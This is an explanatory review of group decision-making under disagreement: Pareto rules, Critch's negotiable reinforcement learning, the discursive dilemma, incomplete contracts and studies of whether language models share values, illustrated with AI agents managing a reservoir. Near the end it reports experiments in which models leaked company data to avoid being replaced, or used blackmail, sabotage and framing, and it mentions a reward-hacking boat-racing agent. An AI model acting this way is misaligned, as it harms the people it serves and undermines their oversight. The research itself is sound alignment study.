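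This result, which suggests that vague beliefs make the problem easier, treats every probability in a range as equally plausible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) lets agents find some probabilities more plausible than others. The group then has to ignore at least one member unless there is a probability that all its members consider most plausible. Two agents with almost identical ranges could fail this condition if one thought 0.60 most plausible and the other 0.61.

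Agents can have opposite reasons even when they share the same range of probabilities. In an example from Kurata and Nakamura, two politicians think that the probability of some event is between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would be worth 30 to Ann if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob's values are the reverse. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is worth 10 to Ann if the probability is 0.8 and 10 to Bob if it is 0.2. Yet the reform's combined value to them is −40 whether or not the event happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respected this kind of shared reluctance would, in most cases, have to ignore some members' values.

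Imprecise beliefs cause more of the trouble than imprecise values do. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. They find that a group can respect its members' shared reluctance to judge by considering several sets of values instead of settling on one. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may also be too strict for people with imprecise beliefs.

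### An AI system that settles the bet

All these proposals weaken the Pareto principle. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) keeps the principle but gives up fixed weights. In the paper, two parties, such as two countries or a couple with a household robot, share one AI system. They choose a policy that specifies what the system does after any observation. The policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

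In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Halving the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gave their values fixed weights could not follow this policy. With equal weights it would always halve the cake, and with very unequal ones it would always give the whole cake to the same person.

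Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy has to use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also has to change the parties' relative weights as the system makes observations, according to the rule

new weight ∝ original weight × probability the party gave to what the system observed

Suppose the cooperative and the trust shared such a system and started with equal weights, and the cooperative gave a dry April a probability of 0.8 while the trust gave it 0.2. If April was dry, each side's weight would be multiplied by the probability it gave, making the ratio 4 to 1 in the cooperative's favor. In May, the system would choose an action worth 3 to the cooperative and nothing to the trust over one worth 10 to the trust and nothing to the cooperative, because 4 × 3 is more than 1 × 10. If both made the same forecasts for May, a dry May would raise the ratio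 to 16 to 1, and a wet May would make the weights equal again.

The trust would lose influence because it was wrong about the rain, though that error has no bearing on how much fish matter. Both parties would still accept this in advance, since each expects its own forecast to be right. Critch suggests that someone who combined several outlooks this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question when they were settling a bet.

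Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple system of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted the system to reach goal 1 and was certain that every move would work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. The researchers first made every move work. The system headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. By then the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold, because the second principal had given eight straight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17.

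When the researchers made the ice slippery, the first move slipped. The first principal had given slipping a probability of zero, so its weight fell permanently to zero. An overconfident party can therefore lose all its influence over the system after a single observation.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal expected at each step. In the run without slips, this second principal's expectations fell sharply when the system turned away from goal 2. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. A Pareto optimal policy therefore needs something outside the policy to keep the parties cooperating, such as a commitment that the loser can't withdraw.

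Critch acknowledges other gaps in the theorem. It ignores what each party could get without a deal, and even a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto optimal. Parties may also gain by lying about their beliefs. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them, which Critch calls unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen evidence it hasn't. The parties might do better by exchanging information before they bet.

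### What consent can justify

Two people who bet on a horse race have opposite beliefs, but the loser still has to pay. Mongin allows for this by distinguishing the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. Voters acting strategically might unanimously elect a president whom many of them like less than a rival. The Pareto principle doesn't support that result, since the voters didn't all prefer the winner, but their votes still make the result legitimate. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, though not one serious enough to cast doubt on the principle.

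The same distinction applies to the reservoir. If both agents sign the plan and the summer is dry, the trust can't demand its water back on the grounds that its forecast was wrong. But the river authority can't cite the two signatures as evidence that the plan was good for the parties. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

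Consent is less convincing when an agent gives it for someone else. The trust's members may have told their agent to protect the fish without intending to let it take risks on the weather. The members could require the agent to tell them whenever its vote depends on a forecast that another party disputes. The fishing village downstream has no agent in the talks, so it hasn't consented.

Consent also doesn't stop the loser from regretting the deal. After the summer, one of the two parties will have 0 when it could have had 6. This may not matter if they never have to agree again, because the water is gone. But these agents have to agree on another release next month, and the loser may not sign that plan as readily as this one.

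### Whether the parties would still sign after hearing each other's reasons

Whether the agreement would survive a frank discussion depends on how the forecasts change and how good the alternative is. Suppose the agents' forecasts and values stay the same, but the alternative, not holding the water, is worth 4 or 1 to each party instead of 6.

| Value of not holding, to each party | Do both sign on their own forecasts? | Shared forecasts that would keep both | Would both sign on either agent's forecast? |
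|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | None | No |
| 4 | Yes | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | No |
| 1 | Yes | Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Yes |

When the alternative is worth 6, the agents will keep signing only if they continue to disagree. Their forecasts can move somewhat closer, to 0.7 and 0.3 for example, and each agent will still expect 7. But the agreement ends if they come to share a forecast, whatever it is.

When the alternative is worth 4, the plan passes the no-betting test, and both agents would still support it if their forecasts converged near the middle. They would no longer both support it if one agent fully adopted the other's forecast. If the trust's agent accepted a forecast of 0.8, it would expect only 2 from holding the water, which is less than the 4 from the alternative.

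When the alternative is worth 1, either agent could adopt the other's forecast and still sign. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes this as a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the deal on each party's beliefs. It is the best of these tests for a lasting agreement, because the agreement survives if either agent persuades the other. The agreement can still fail if their combined evidence points to a forecast outside the range of their original ones, such as 0.95.

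The agents can apply this test without revealing how much they value the water, because each only has to say whether it would still sign if it accepted the other's forecast.

Even without discussion, each agent can learn something from the other's willingness to sign. The cooperative gains only in a dry summer, so its signature is evidence that it expects one. If the two agents had started from a common prior, as in Aumann's theorem, this inference would stop the original plan. Suppose it was common knowledge that both wanted to sign. Averaged over all the situations still possible, their expected gains would have to total more than 12, but the plan never gives them a combined gain of more than 10. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published a general result of this kind in 1982. Gilboa and colleagues take the large volume of trading in financial markets as a sign that people's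 beliefs really differ. But if two copies of the same language model both signed the original plan, we would have good reason to suspect that one had ignored what the other's signature implied.

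## Deciding new cases without a shared rationale

To apply an old agreement to a new case, agents have to know the reasons behind it, but a group that agrees on a decision may be unable to agree on the reasons for it. This can happen even when every member votes sincerely and holds consistent opinions.

### Votes on reasons and votes on conclusions

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of three judges hearing an injury claim. By law, the defendant is liable only if he both caused the harm and had a duty of care.

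| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on each reason and then apply the law to the results. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts in 1986. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that discusses its reasons. The two methods give different results here because a different pair of judges supports each reason, and only Judge C belongs to both pairs.

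Neither procedure is clearly better. A vote on the conclusion gives the defendant the result most judges think he should get, but that verdict contradicts the majority's views on the reasons. If the judges vote on the reasons instead, the court can explain its verdict, but most of its judges think the verdict is wrong. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit points out that people who want citizens to decide things by reasoned debate face the same choice, since it is unclear whether each citizen or the public as a whole has to be consistent.

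A better voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In 2002, Pettit and the political philosopher Christian List proved that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent opinions from members, count all members equally, decide each question by the same standard using only the votes on that question, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.

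### A unanimous decision with no majority for any reason

Suppose the three agents at the reservoir adopt a rule to hold water whenever drinking water, crops or fish are at risk. In March they disagree about which of these is at risk.

| | Drinking water at risk? | Crops at risk? | Fish at risk? | Hold the water? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's agent | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cooperative's agent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
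| Trust's agent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three vote to hold the water, yet the group rejects every reason for doing so by two to one. If the agents had voted on the reasons and then applied their rule, they would have released water that all of them wanted to keep. (Their unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense, since each agent denies the risks that the others cite.)

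The group has agreed on a decision but not on a reason for it, which causes trouble as soon as something changes. Suppose the dam's engineers ask in April whether they can release some water, as long as they keep enough to deal with the risk that worried the agents. The agents can't answer as a group, because drinking water, crops and fish need different amounts and the group never agreed that any of them was in danger.

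Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studies when votes on reasons can overturn a unanimous decision. His first example is the reverse of the reservoir case: three judges all reject a claim for damages, but each of the three conditions for awarding them has majority support.

A simple remedy for the reservoir rule is to accept any reason that at least a third of the agents accept. If every agent accepts at least one of the three reasons, at least one reason must have that much support. With three agents, a single vote is then enough to establish a risk. Nehring's judges need a higher quota because their law requires all three conditions. The court would have to demand more than two-thirds support for each condition, so no single quota works for both kinds of rule.

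Some rules have no remedy of this kind. Suppose the agents add the safety of the dam as a fourth consideration and agree to hold water only if at least two of the four are at risk. All three think the dam is unsafe, and each sees a different second risk, so all vote to hold. But if the group needs two votes to accept a risk, it accepts only the danger to the dam and must release the water. Accepting a risk on a single vote can cause the opposite mistake. If each agent saw only one risk, different from the others', the group would accept three risks and hold the water, although every agent wanted to release it. Nehring proves that when a rule requires some but not all of four or more conditions, every method of voting on the conditions separately can overturn a unanimous decision, unless one member is a dictator.

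Nehring shows that whenever separate experts decide separate questions, the group can take an action that all of them oppose. Suppose each agent decides the question it knows most about. The city's agent thinks only the crops are at risk, the cooperative's agent thinks only the fish are, and the trust's agent thinks only the drinking water is. All three want to hold the water, but each reports that its own subject is safe, so the group releases it.

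A group can always respect unanimity if it stops treating the questions separately. One method considers the reasons and the conclusion together and picks the set of judgements whose least popular judgement has the most support. But a change of mind about one question can then alter the group's view of another. In Nehring's example, a panel of seven judges finds that a defendant was negligent but had no duty of care. After two judges change their minds about the duty, the panel finds that he had a duty but was not negligent, although no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

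Nehring doesn't think a group should always follow its members' unanimous preference. Suppose an investment will return ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, slightly less than the 10% needed to break even, so neither wants to invest. But averaging their estimates gives each event a probability of 50%, and so the investment a 25% chance of success. If the money is their own, Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting their refusal. If they are trustees investing for a child, only the information in their estimates matters, not their preferences themselves, and the group could be justified in investing.

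Each agent at the reservoir speaks for a principal with a stake in the water, so a unanimous vote deserves respect as a sign that all three principals would consent. But the fishing village downstream has no agent, and the three agents are more like trustees for it. They couldn't justify a decision to the village by saying that they had all wanted it.

### Whether a group has to reason as a group

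Pettit accepts that groups with incompletely theorized agreements escape the dilemma in any single decision, because they never vote on their reasons. But he argues that they face it over time, because their past decisions begin to serve as reasons. His example is a political party that votes on taxes in March, defence spending in June and other spending in September.

| | Raise taxes? | Increase defence spending? | Increase other spending? |
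|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No, reduce it |
| Member B | No | No, reduce it | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a budget that could add up. The party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

Pettit argues from cases like this that a group has to form reasons as a group. People who pursue a purpose together must make judgements about how to pursue it, and these build up into a record. Eventually the record will require one answer to a new question when most members prefer another. If the group follows the majority every time, its actions will work against each other and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. It could revise an old decision instead, but a group that always did so would have no commitments anyone could rely on. So it must often follow its record against the current wishes of its members.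 Pettit concludes that such a group has a mind of its own, since it can hold a judgement that every member rejects.

Pettit's argument depends on the group having a common purpose. A political party that contradicts itself fails at something its members are trying to do together, but the city, the cooperative and the trust may share only a dam. They still can't promise 6 units of water to the crops and 6 to the river when there are only 10, but avoiding that mistake requires only consistent commitments, which is less than Pettit asks for. They could keep a running total of the water already promised without taking any view on why each was entitled to its share.

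Kornhauser and Sager (2004) doubt that a group can meet the standard we apply to a person. Someone torn between several interests can hope that her values, taken together, support her decision. A group can vote in a way that makes its reasons coherent or its outcomes coherent, but it can't always do both. If that is right, the most we can ask is that a group be consistent enough for others to deal with it.

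### Precedents, narrow rules and referees

Courts have long decided cases without a majority agreeing on the reason. In the Tidewater case of 1949, five of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that residents of the District of Columbia could sue residents of other states in federal court. Three of the five thought the District was not a state but Congress could give its residents this right anyway. The other two thought it counted as a state. A majority of the Court rejected each argument, but the rule is still law. In the Burnham case of 1990, all nine justices agreed that a California court could hear a suit against a man who had received the court papers while visiting the state, but no explanation had the support of five justices.

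According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, nobody doubts who won such cases, but legal scholars agree that the cases make confusing precedents. After Tidewater, some courts followed the justices' votes on the reasons and others followed the outcome. The study also examines 14 cases in which a majority shared an intermediate reason but disagreed about the deeper reason for it. A language model classified later citations as favourable or unfavourable. Later judges treated the shared reason more favourably than the leading opinion's deeper one in nine cases, less favourably in three, and equally in two. Both the differences and the sample were small.

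The study presents this as evidence against Pettit's view, because later judges seem to attribute to the Court whatever a majority supported rather than a complete set of reasons. The study also gives modest support to Sunstein's view, because a low-level reason that most judges accept seems to help a decision guide later cases, even when those judges disagree about the theory behind it.

Precedent can settle some new cases without a shared reason. Suppose the agents held water last March, when the reservoir was 60% full and there were eggs in the gravel. This March it is 50% full and there are eggs again. Everything that favoured holding the water is at least as strong as before, so the earlier decision covers this case. The agents only have to agree on which way each fact counts. But if the reservoir is 50% full and the eggs have hatched, the lower water level favours holding more strongly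 than last year, while the hatched eggs favour it less. The agents then need a way to weigh these facts against each other, as Alexander's objection to reasoning by analogy implies.

A narrow rule, such as the limit on the flow below the dam, covers far more cases, since a gauge reading is enough to apply it. But it also applies in cases its makers never considered. If disease broke out among the fish, for example, the limit would forbid the large release that might save them, even though the trust accepted the limit to protect fish. The three agents can vote for an exception if they all want one, but if only the trust's agent does, the others can insist on the rule as written.

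The agents could also appoint a referee, such as the river authority. A single referee doesn't face the discursive dilemma, because a single decision-maker can hold a consistent set of reasons even when a majority can't. But if the referee explains its rulings, it gradually gives the group a rationale that the parties never agreed to, and one of them may eventually find it unacceptable. Unexplained rulings avoid this problem, but the parties can't predict them.

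### What fills the gaps in a contract

Economists study the same problem in contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do and what it gets in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people normally can't write one. They can't foresee everything, and writing down everything they do foresee would cost too much. Some facts matter to the parties, but no court could verify them. A party may also keep quiet about a gap to protect a secret. The cooperative, for instance, might not propose a clause about failing canals if it knew that its main canal was about to fail. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they know more.

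Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the instructions people give to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A complete contract with a model would have to specify the right reward for every possible response to every possible input, and there are far too many combinations to list. Both works are mainly about how well an AI system serves the people who direct it. With three principals the problem is harder, because there is no single set of intentions to consult when the instructions don't cover a case.

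People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the unwritten terms. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for a broken one or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems learn to consult the outside institutions and customs that people rely on. They don't suggest building a community's norms into the robot, because norms depend too much on circumstances. For example, nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, unless the vase was sacred to the patients.

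This could help the agents deal with the fish disease. If water users along the river have always let more water through to stop an epidemic, the agents can treat that custom as an unwritten exception to the flow limit, without agreeing on why they adopted the limit. But this works only if the custom exists and all three principals recognise it, and the same is true of relying on law.

### Who decides when the contract runs out

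If custom doesn't settle the matter, someone needs the authority to decide. A standard result in economics is that control should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the value the parties create together. If a quick response to emergencies in the river matters most, the trust's agent might get the right to order a release. But agents with different values have no agreed measure of joint value, since they disagree about how much fish are worth compared with wheat. They can still divide control by subject, giving the trust the river and the cooperative the canals, but as with Nehring's experts, their separate decisions may together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

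Formal control can also differ from control in practice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent puts less effort into gathering information if its principal has both the right and the knowledge to overrule it. If the river authority could overrule the trust's agent and also had its own fish inspectors, the agent would have less reason to investigate the disease.

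The parties can also renegotiate. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, ask how far parties can fill gaps in a contract by including a procedure for revising its terms. They find severe limits, because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one. Suppose the agents agree that if they can't settle an emergency within a day, the river authority will let all the water run to the sea. The threat is meant to make them compromise, but once the day is over, all three would rather cancel the clause than lose the water. If they foresee this, the threat won't have much effect.

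Renegotiation also makes bargaining power matter again. If the disease breaks out after the city has built its pipeline, the city's agent can demand payment for agreeing to a release. The pipeline alone might not end the agreement, because nobody reopens it, but the agreement might fail later when an unforeseen case forces the parties to renegotiate on new terms.

Adding more clauses in advance can make this worse. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that a clause for one event leaves less to argue about if that event happens, but its terms become a reference point that can hinder negotiation if a different event happens. If the contract gives the cooperative 5 units in a drought, its members may feel entitled to 5 units in an epidemic too, and treat any smaller offer as a loss.

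### How the risk accumulates

Even if most new cases cause no trouble, an agreement that has to cover many of them will probably meet one that does. Suppose that 5% of new cases divide the parties and that the cases are independent. The chance of getting through 50 cases without a dispute is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. By the fourteenth case, it is more likely than not that there has already been a dispute. The 5% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

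| Share of new cases that divide the parties | No dispute in 10 cases | No dispute in 50 cases | No dispute in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Three agents that vote once a month take more than four years to reach 50 cases. Agents that apply a rule to thousands of transactions a day could reach 50 in minutes, so they would need far fewer disputes per case for their agreement to last as long.

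The cases may also not be independent. Suppose the 50 cases come in five seasons of ten, and the cases in a season either all divide the parties or none do. If 5% of seasons are divisive, the chance of avoiding a dispute rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%, but any dispute would affect ten decisions instead of one.

An agreement can survive a dispute. If a referee could settle nine disputes out of ten to everyone's satisfaction, only 0.5% of new cases would lead to an unsettled dispute, and the agreement would have a 78% chance of surviving all 50. For agents that expect many new cases, a good way to settle disputes may therefore be more useful than a longer list of rules. They could also record a low-level reason each time they settled a dispute, which would make the next similar case less likely to divide them.

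### Training on behaviour and training on reasons

The argument so far depends on the assumption that agents with different reasons will act differently in new cases. Two experiments from 2026 test something close to this in individual models, by comparing models taught only what to do with models also taught why.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, began with a deliberately trivial example. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one set, the reason was that good things should be affordable, and in the other, it was a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, which the conversations had never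 mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The researchers then tested the method on more serious behaviour, using a scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models, first on documents explaining why an AI system shouldn't act to preserve itself, then on examples of good behaviour in simple conversations. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on the examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, though, this simpler method did nearly as well on one of the models.

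Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the reasons for them, and a third, as long as the second, split them into more detailed rules. Both longer versions led to better behaviour in new situations than the bare rules did, so detailed rules can partly substitute for reasons. But reasons did more to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with reasons. In the other model, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

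Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They placed it in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to do such things in similar situations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also tended to discuss the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

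The researchers got an even better rate, about 1%, from a much smaller set of examples. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gave a thoughtful answer, but the model itself faced no temptation. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. The examples with ethical discussion came from a model with extra instructions, so they may have been better in other ways too. The reasons were also explanations addressed to the user, which may not match what caused the model's behaviour. Still, training on behaviour alone did worse even though its situations were much like the test, which should have been an advantage.

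Both studies are about how one model generalises. Neither had several agents make decisions together, so applying the results to groups is an inference. The cheese experiment supports it best. If the two copies had been choosing cheese for a shared kitchen, they could have agreed every time, and an observer might have concluded that they had the same values, but they might well have disagreed when choosing a car.

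If the inference is right, the city, the cooperative and the trust might make their agreements last longer by training their agents on the reason for a rule as well as the rule. If all three agents had learned that the flow limit exists to keep young fish alive, they would have a common basis for deciding whether to break it during the epidemic. The principals would first have to agree on the purpose of this one rule, but they could still disagree about how much fish matter compared with wheat.

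## Whether models that reach the same verdict share values

The two cheese models had different values because researchers had trained them that way. Nobody deliberately gives ordinary models from different companies different values, so when they reach the same verdict, it is unclear whether they also agree on the values behind it. Researchers have begun to measure this by comparing the values that models cite in their explanations. When one model is used for several agents with instructions to hold different values, the agents may still have much the same values.

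### Counting shared values

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models judge 1,000 everyday disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. They picked the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. In one post, a man accepted his daughter's thanks for a dinner without mentioning that he had paid from an account he shared with his partner.

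OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the disputes in pairs. A model could blame the person who wrote the post, the other party, both or neither, or say that it needed more information. Both models answered at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of the disputes and never agreed on 9%. The two pairs that included Gemini agreed immediately on just over half.

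Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each explanation and chose up to five values that it expressed from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and parental care. To compare two explanations, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of values that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the city's agent cites safety, fairness, thrift, honesty and public health to justify its vote, and the trust's agent cites safety, fairness, thrift, wildlife and natural beauty. They share three of the seven distinct values cited, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

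| Values shared, if each cites five | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

When two models gave the same verdict, their average overlap was about 0.4 to 0.5, which means they shared roughly three values out of five and each typically cited two that the other didn't. The overlap was significantly lower for all three pairs when their verdicts differed.

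Models that reach the same verdict for different reasons could disagree in the next case. Suppose GPT and Gemini both excuse a woman who refused to lend her brother her car. GPT cites her right to set boundaries, which it mentions much more often than Gemini does, and Gemini cites how kindly she explained herself. If she refuses rudely next time, GPT's reason would still support excusing her, but Gemini's wouldn't.

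It is hard to say whether an overlap of 0.4 to 0.5 is high without knowing how much a model's cited values overlap when it judges the same dispute twice. If GPT cited only three of the same five values the second time, the differences between GPT and Claude would mean much less. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once to save money, so their results don't include this comparison. Chance is too easy a standard, since two models that each picked five of the 48 values at random would average an overlap of only about 0.06, while almost anyone who writes about a quarrel over children will mention parental care. The results also depend on how one model interpreted the explanations, and that model comes from the same family as one of the debaters.

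### Whether the values or the verdict moved first

In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap in the models' values rose by 30–60% between the first round and the last, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached consensus. Even the larger increase typically amounted to less than one additional shared value, since going from two shared values to three would raise the overlap by 71%.

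The models may have persuaded each other about values and then agreed on the verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked at which values a model picked up from its opponent when it changed its verdict, as a rough sign of which ones were convincing. Claude and Gemini often picked up GPT's concern for autonomy and boundaries, while GPT most often picked up empathy. But the results would look the same if a model changed its verdict for some other reason and then wrote an explanation to fit, because a defence of the person who set a boundary will usually mention boundaries, whoever writes it.

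The order of speaking had a large effect on verdicts. In a second set of debates, the models took turns, so the second speaker saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT immediately agreed with Claude nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, while Claude immediately agreed only about 40% of the time when GPT spoke first. Yet in their simultaneous debates, where GPT gave its first verdict before seeing Claude's, it changed that verdict just 3% of the time. GPT had the same training in both formats, so at least some of this agreement came from the order of speaking and not from values that the two models already shared.

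*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that after agents read each other's answers in a debate, they contradicted each other less, but their reasoning also overlapped less. In the extreme case, an agent gave an answer with no reasoning. The agents' reasoning became more comparable when they had to give grounds for each claim and respond to every claim the others made. Part of that improvement is automatic, because an agent answering a claim will repeat the claim's vocabulary. So a measure of overlap depends on the format of the explanations as well as on the values behind them.

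### Newer models and human judges

The models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study are now old. Two 2026 studies examined related questions using newer models, although neither included debates between models.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. For some cases, the people and models also chose the principles behind their verdict from a list of ten that included avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

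| | Agreement on verdicts | Overlap in principles, everyday wrongs | Overlap in principles, duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three leading models | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Human judges | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The last two columns use the Jaccard index, but they aren't comparable with the earlier figures, because two judges are more likely to pick the same principles from a list of ten than from a list of 48. The human judges agreed on verdicts almost as often as the models did, but shared far fewer principles. By this measure, shallow agreement is more common among people than among leading models, and a partial overlap between two models' principles doesn't indicate a problem. There were only five human judges, all from a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might have shared even fewer principles.

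People and models overlapped even less, at 0.35 and 0.24, although the leading models matched the majority human verdict in 88–89% of cases. In one case, a driver at a toll booth says they don't have to pay the toll because they stole the car. All three human judges and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the judges said the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while the reason every model gave was that the excuse was morally wrong. If the driver had borrowed the car with permission, the two judges' reason would still rule out the excuse, but the models' reason wouldn't.

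*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 dilemmas. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance. Each model also named the ethical theory it was using. Gemini 3 Flash called about 59% of its answers utilitarian, meaning based on which outcome was best overall, while GPT-5.5 called only about 30% of its answers utilitarian. The 21 disputed dilemmas can't account for the whole gap, so these two models must sometimes have given the same verdict but named different theories.

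These labels are weak evidence of a model's values, though. Madur asked each model the same questions with and without extra reasoning before the answer. The extra reasoning changed the verdict in 1–9% of dilemmas, depending on the model, and changed the theory the model named in 9–19%. If a model can change its theory while its verdict stays the same, two models that name different theories may not differ much. Many of the dilemmas were versions of famous ones from philosophy, so the models may have agreed on some verdicts because the standard answer was in their training data.

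*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's verdict can change with morally irrelevant details of the procedure, such as where the instructions appear in the prompt, although Madur found that rewording a dilemma rarely changed the answer. Two models that agree under one procedure might therefore disagree under another.

### One model in seven roles

If the city, the cooperative and the trust all hired agents that ran on the same model, the agents might agree because of the model, regardless of their instructions. Sela (2026) tested this in *Preserving Disagreement* with a system called the AI Council. Three agents first debated three policy options. Seven evaluators then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing each other's answers. Each evaluator was told to judge by a particular value, such as simplicity or performance, and three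 of the seven were told to judge by security.

Sela ran 120 deliberations on two questions, one about how to protect children in troubled families and the other about how to make housing affordable. In 50 of them, every agent ran on the same small model. In the other 70, each evaluator ran on a different one. Sela measured how far the evaluators' first choices were concentrated on one option:

concentration = (votes for the most popular option − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

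An even split would give 0%, a 4–2–1 split gives 36%, and a unanimous vote gives 100%.

| | Same model for all | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% (about 5.6 votes of 7) | 46.1% (about 4.5 votes) |
| Housing | 46.0% (about 4.5 votes) | 22.9% (about 3.4 votes) |

The evaluators couldn't have copied each other, so much of the agreement in the first column probably came from the model they shared. Using different models also changed which housing option won most often. Public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations when all the agents ran on one model. When they ran on different models, it won 12 of 35 and rent control won 15. Because the result depended so heavily on the choice of model, the single-model deliberations are weak evidence that people with very different priorities could unite behind public housing.

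On child welfare, an intensive programme of family support won all 25 deliberations that used one model and 32 of 35 that used several. It offered families more help than the alternatives, so evaluators with different values may have had good reasons to choose it. Agreement that holds across different models is better evidence that an option really appeals to evaluators with different values, although models from different companies can still share a bias.

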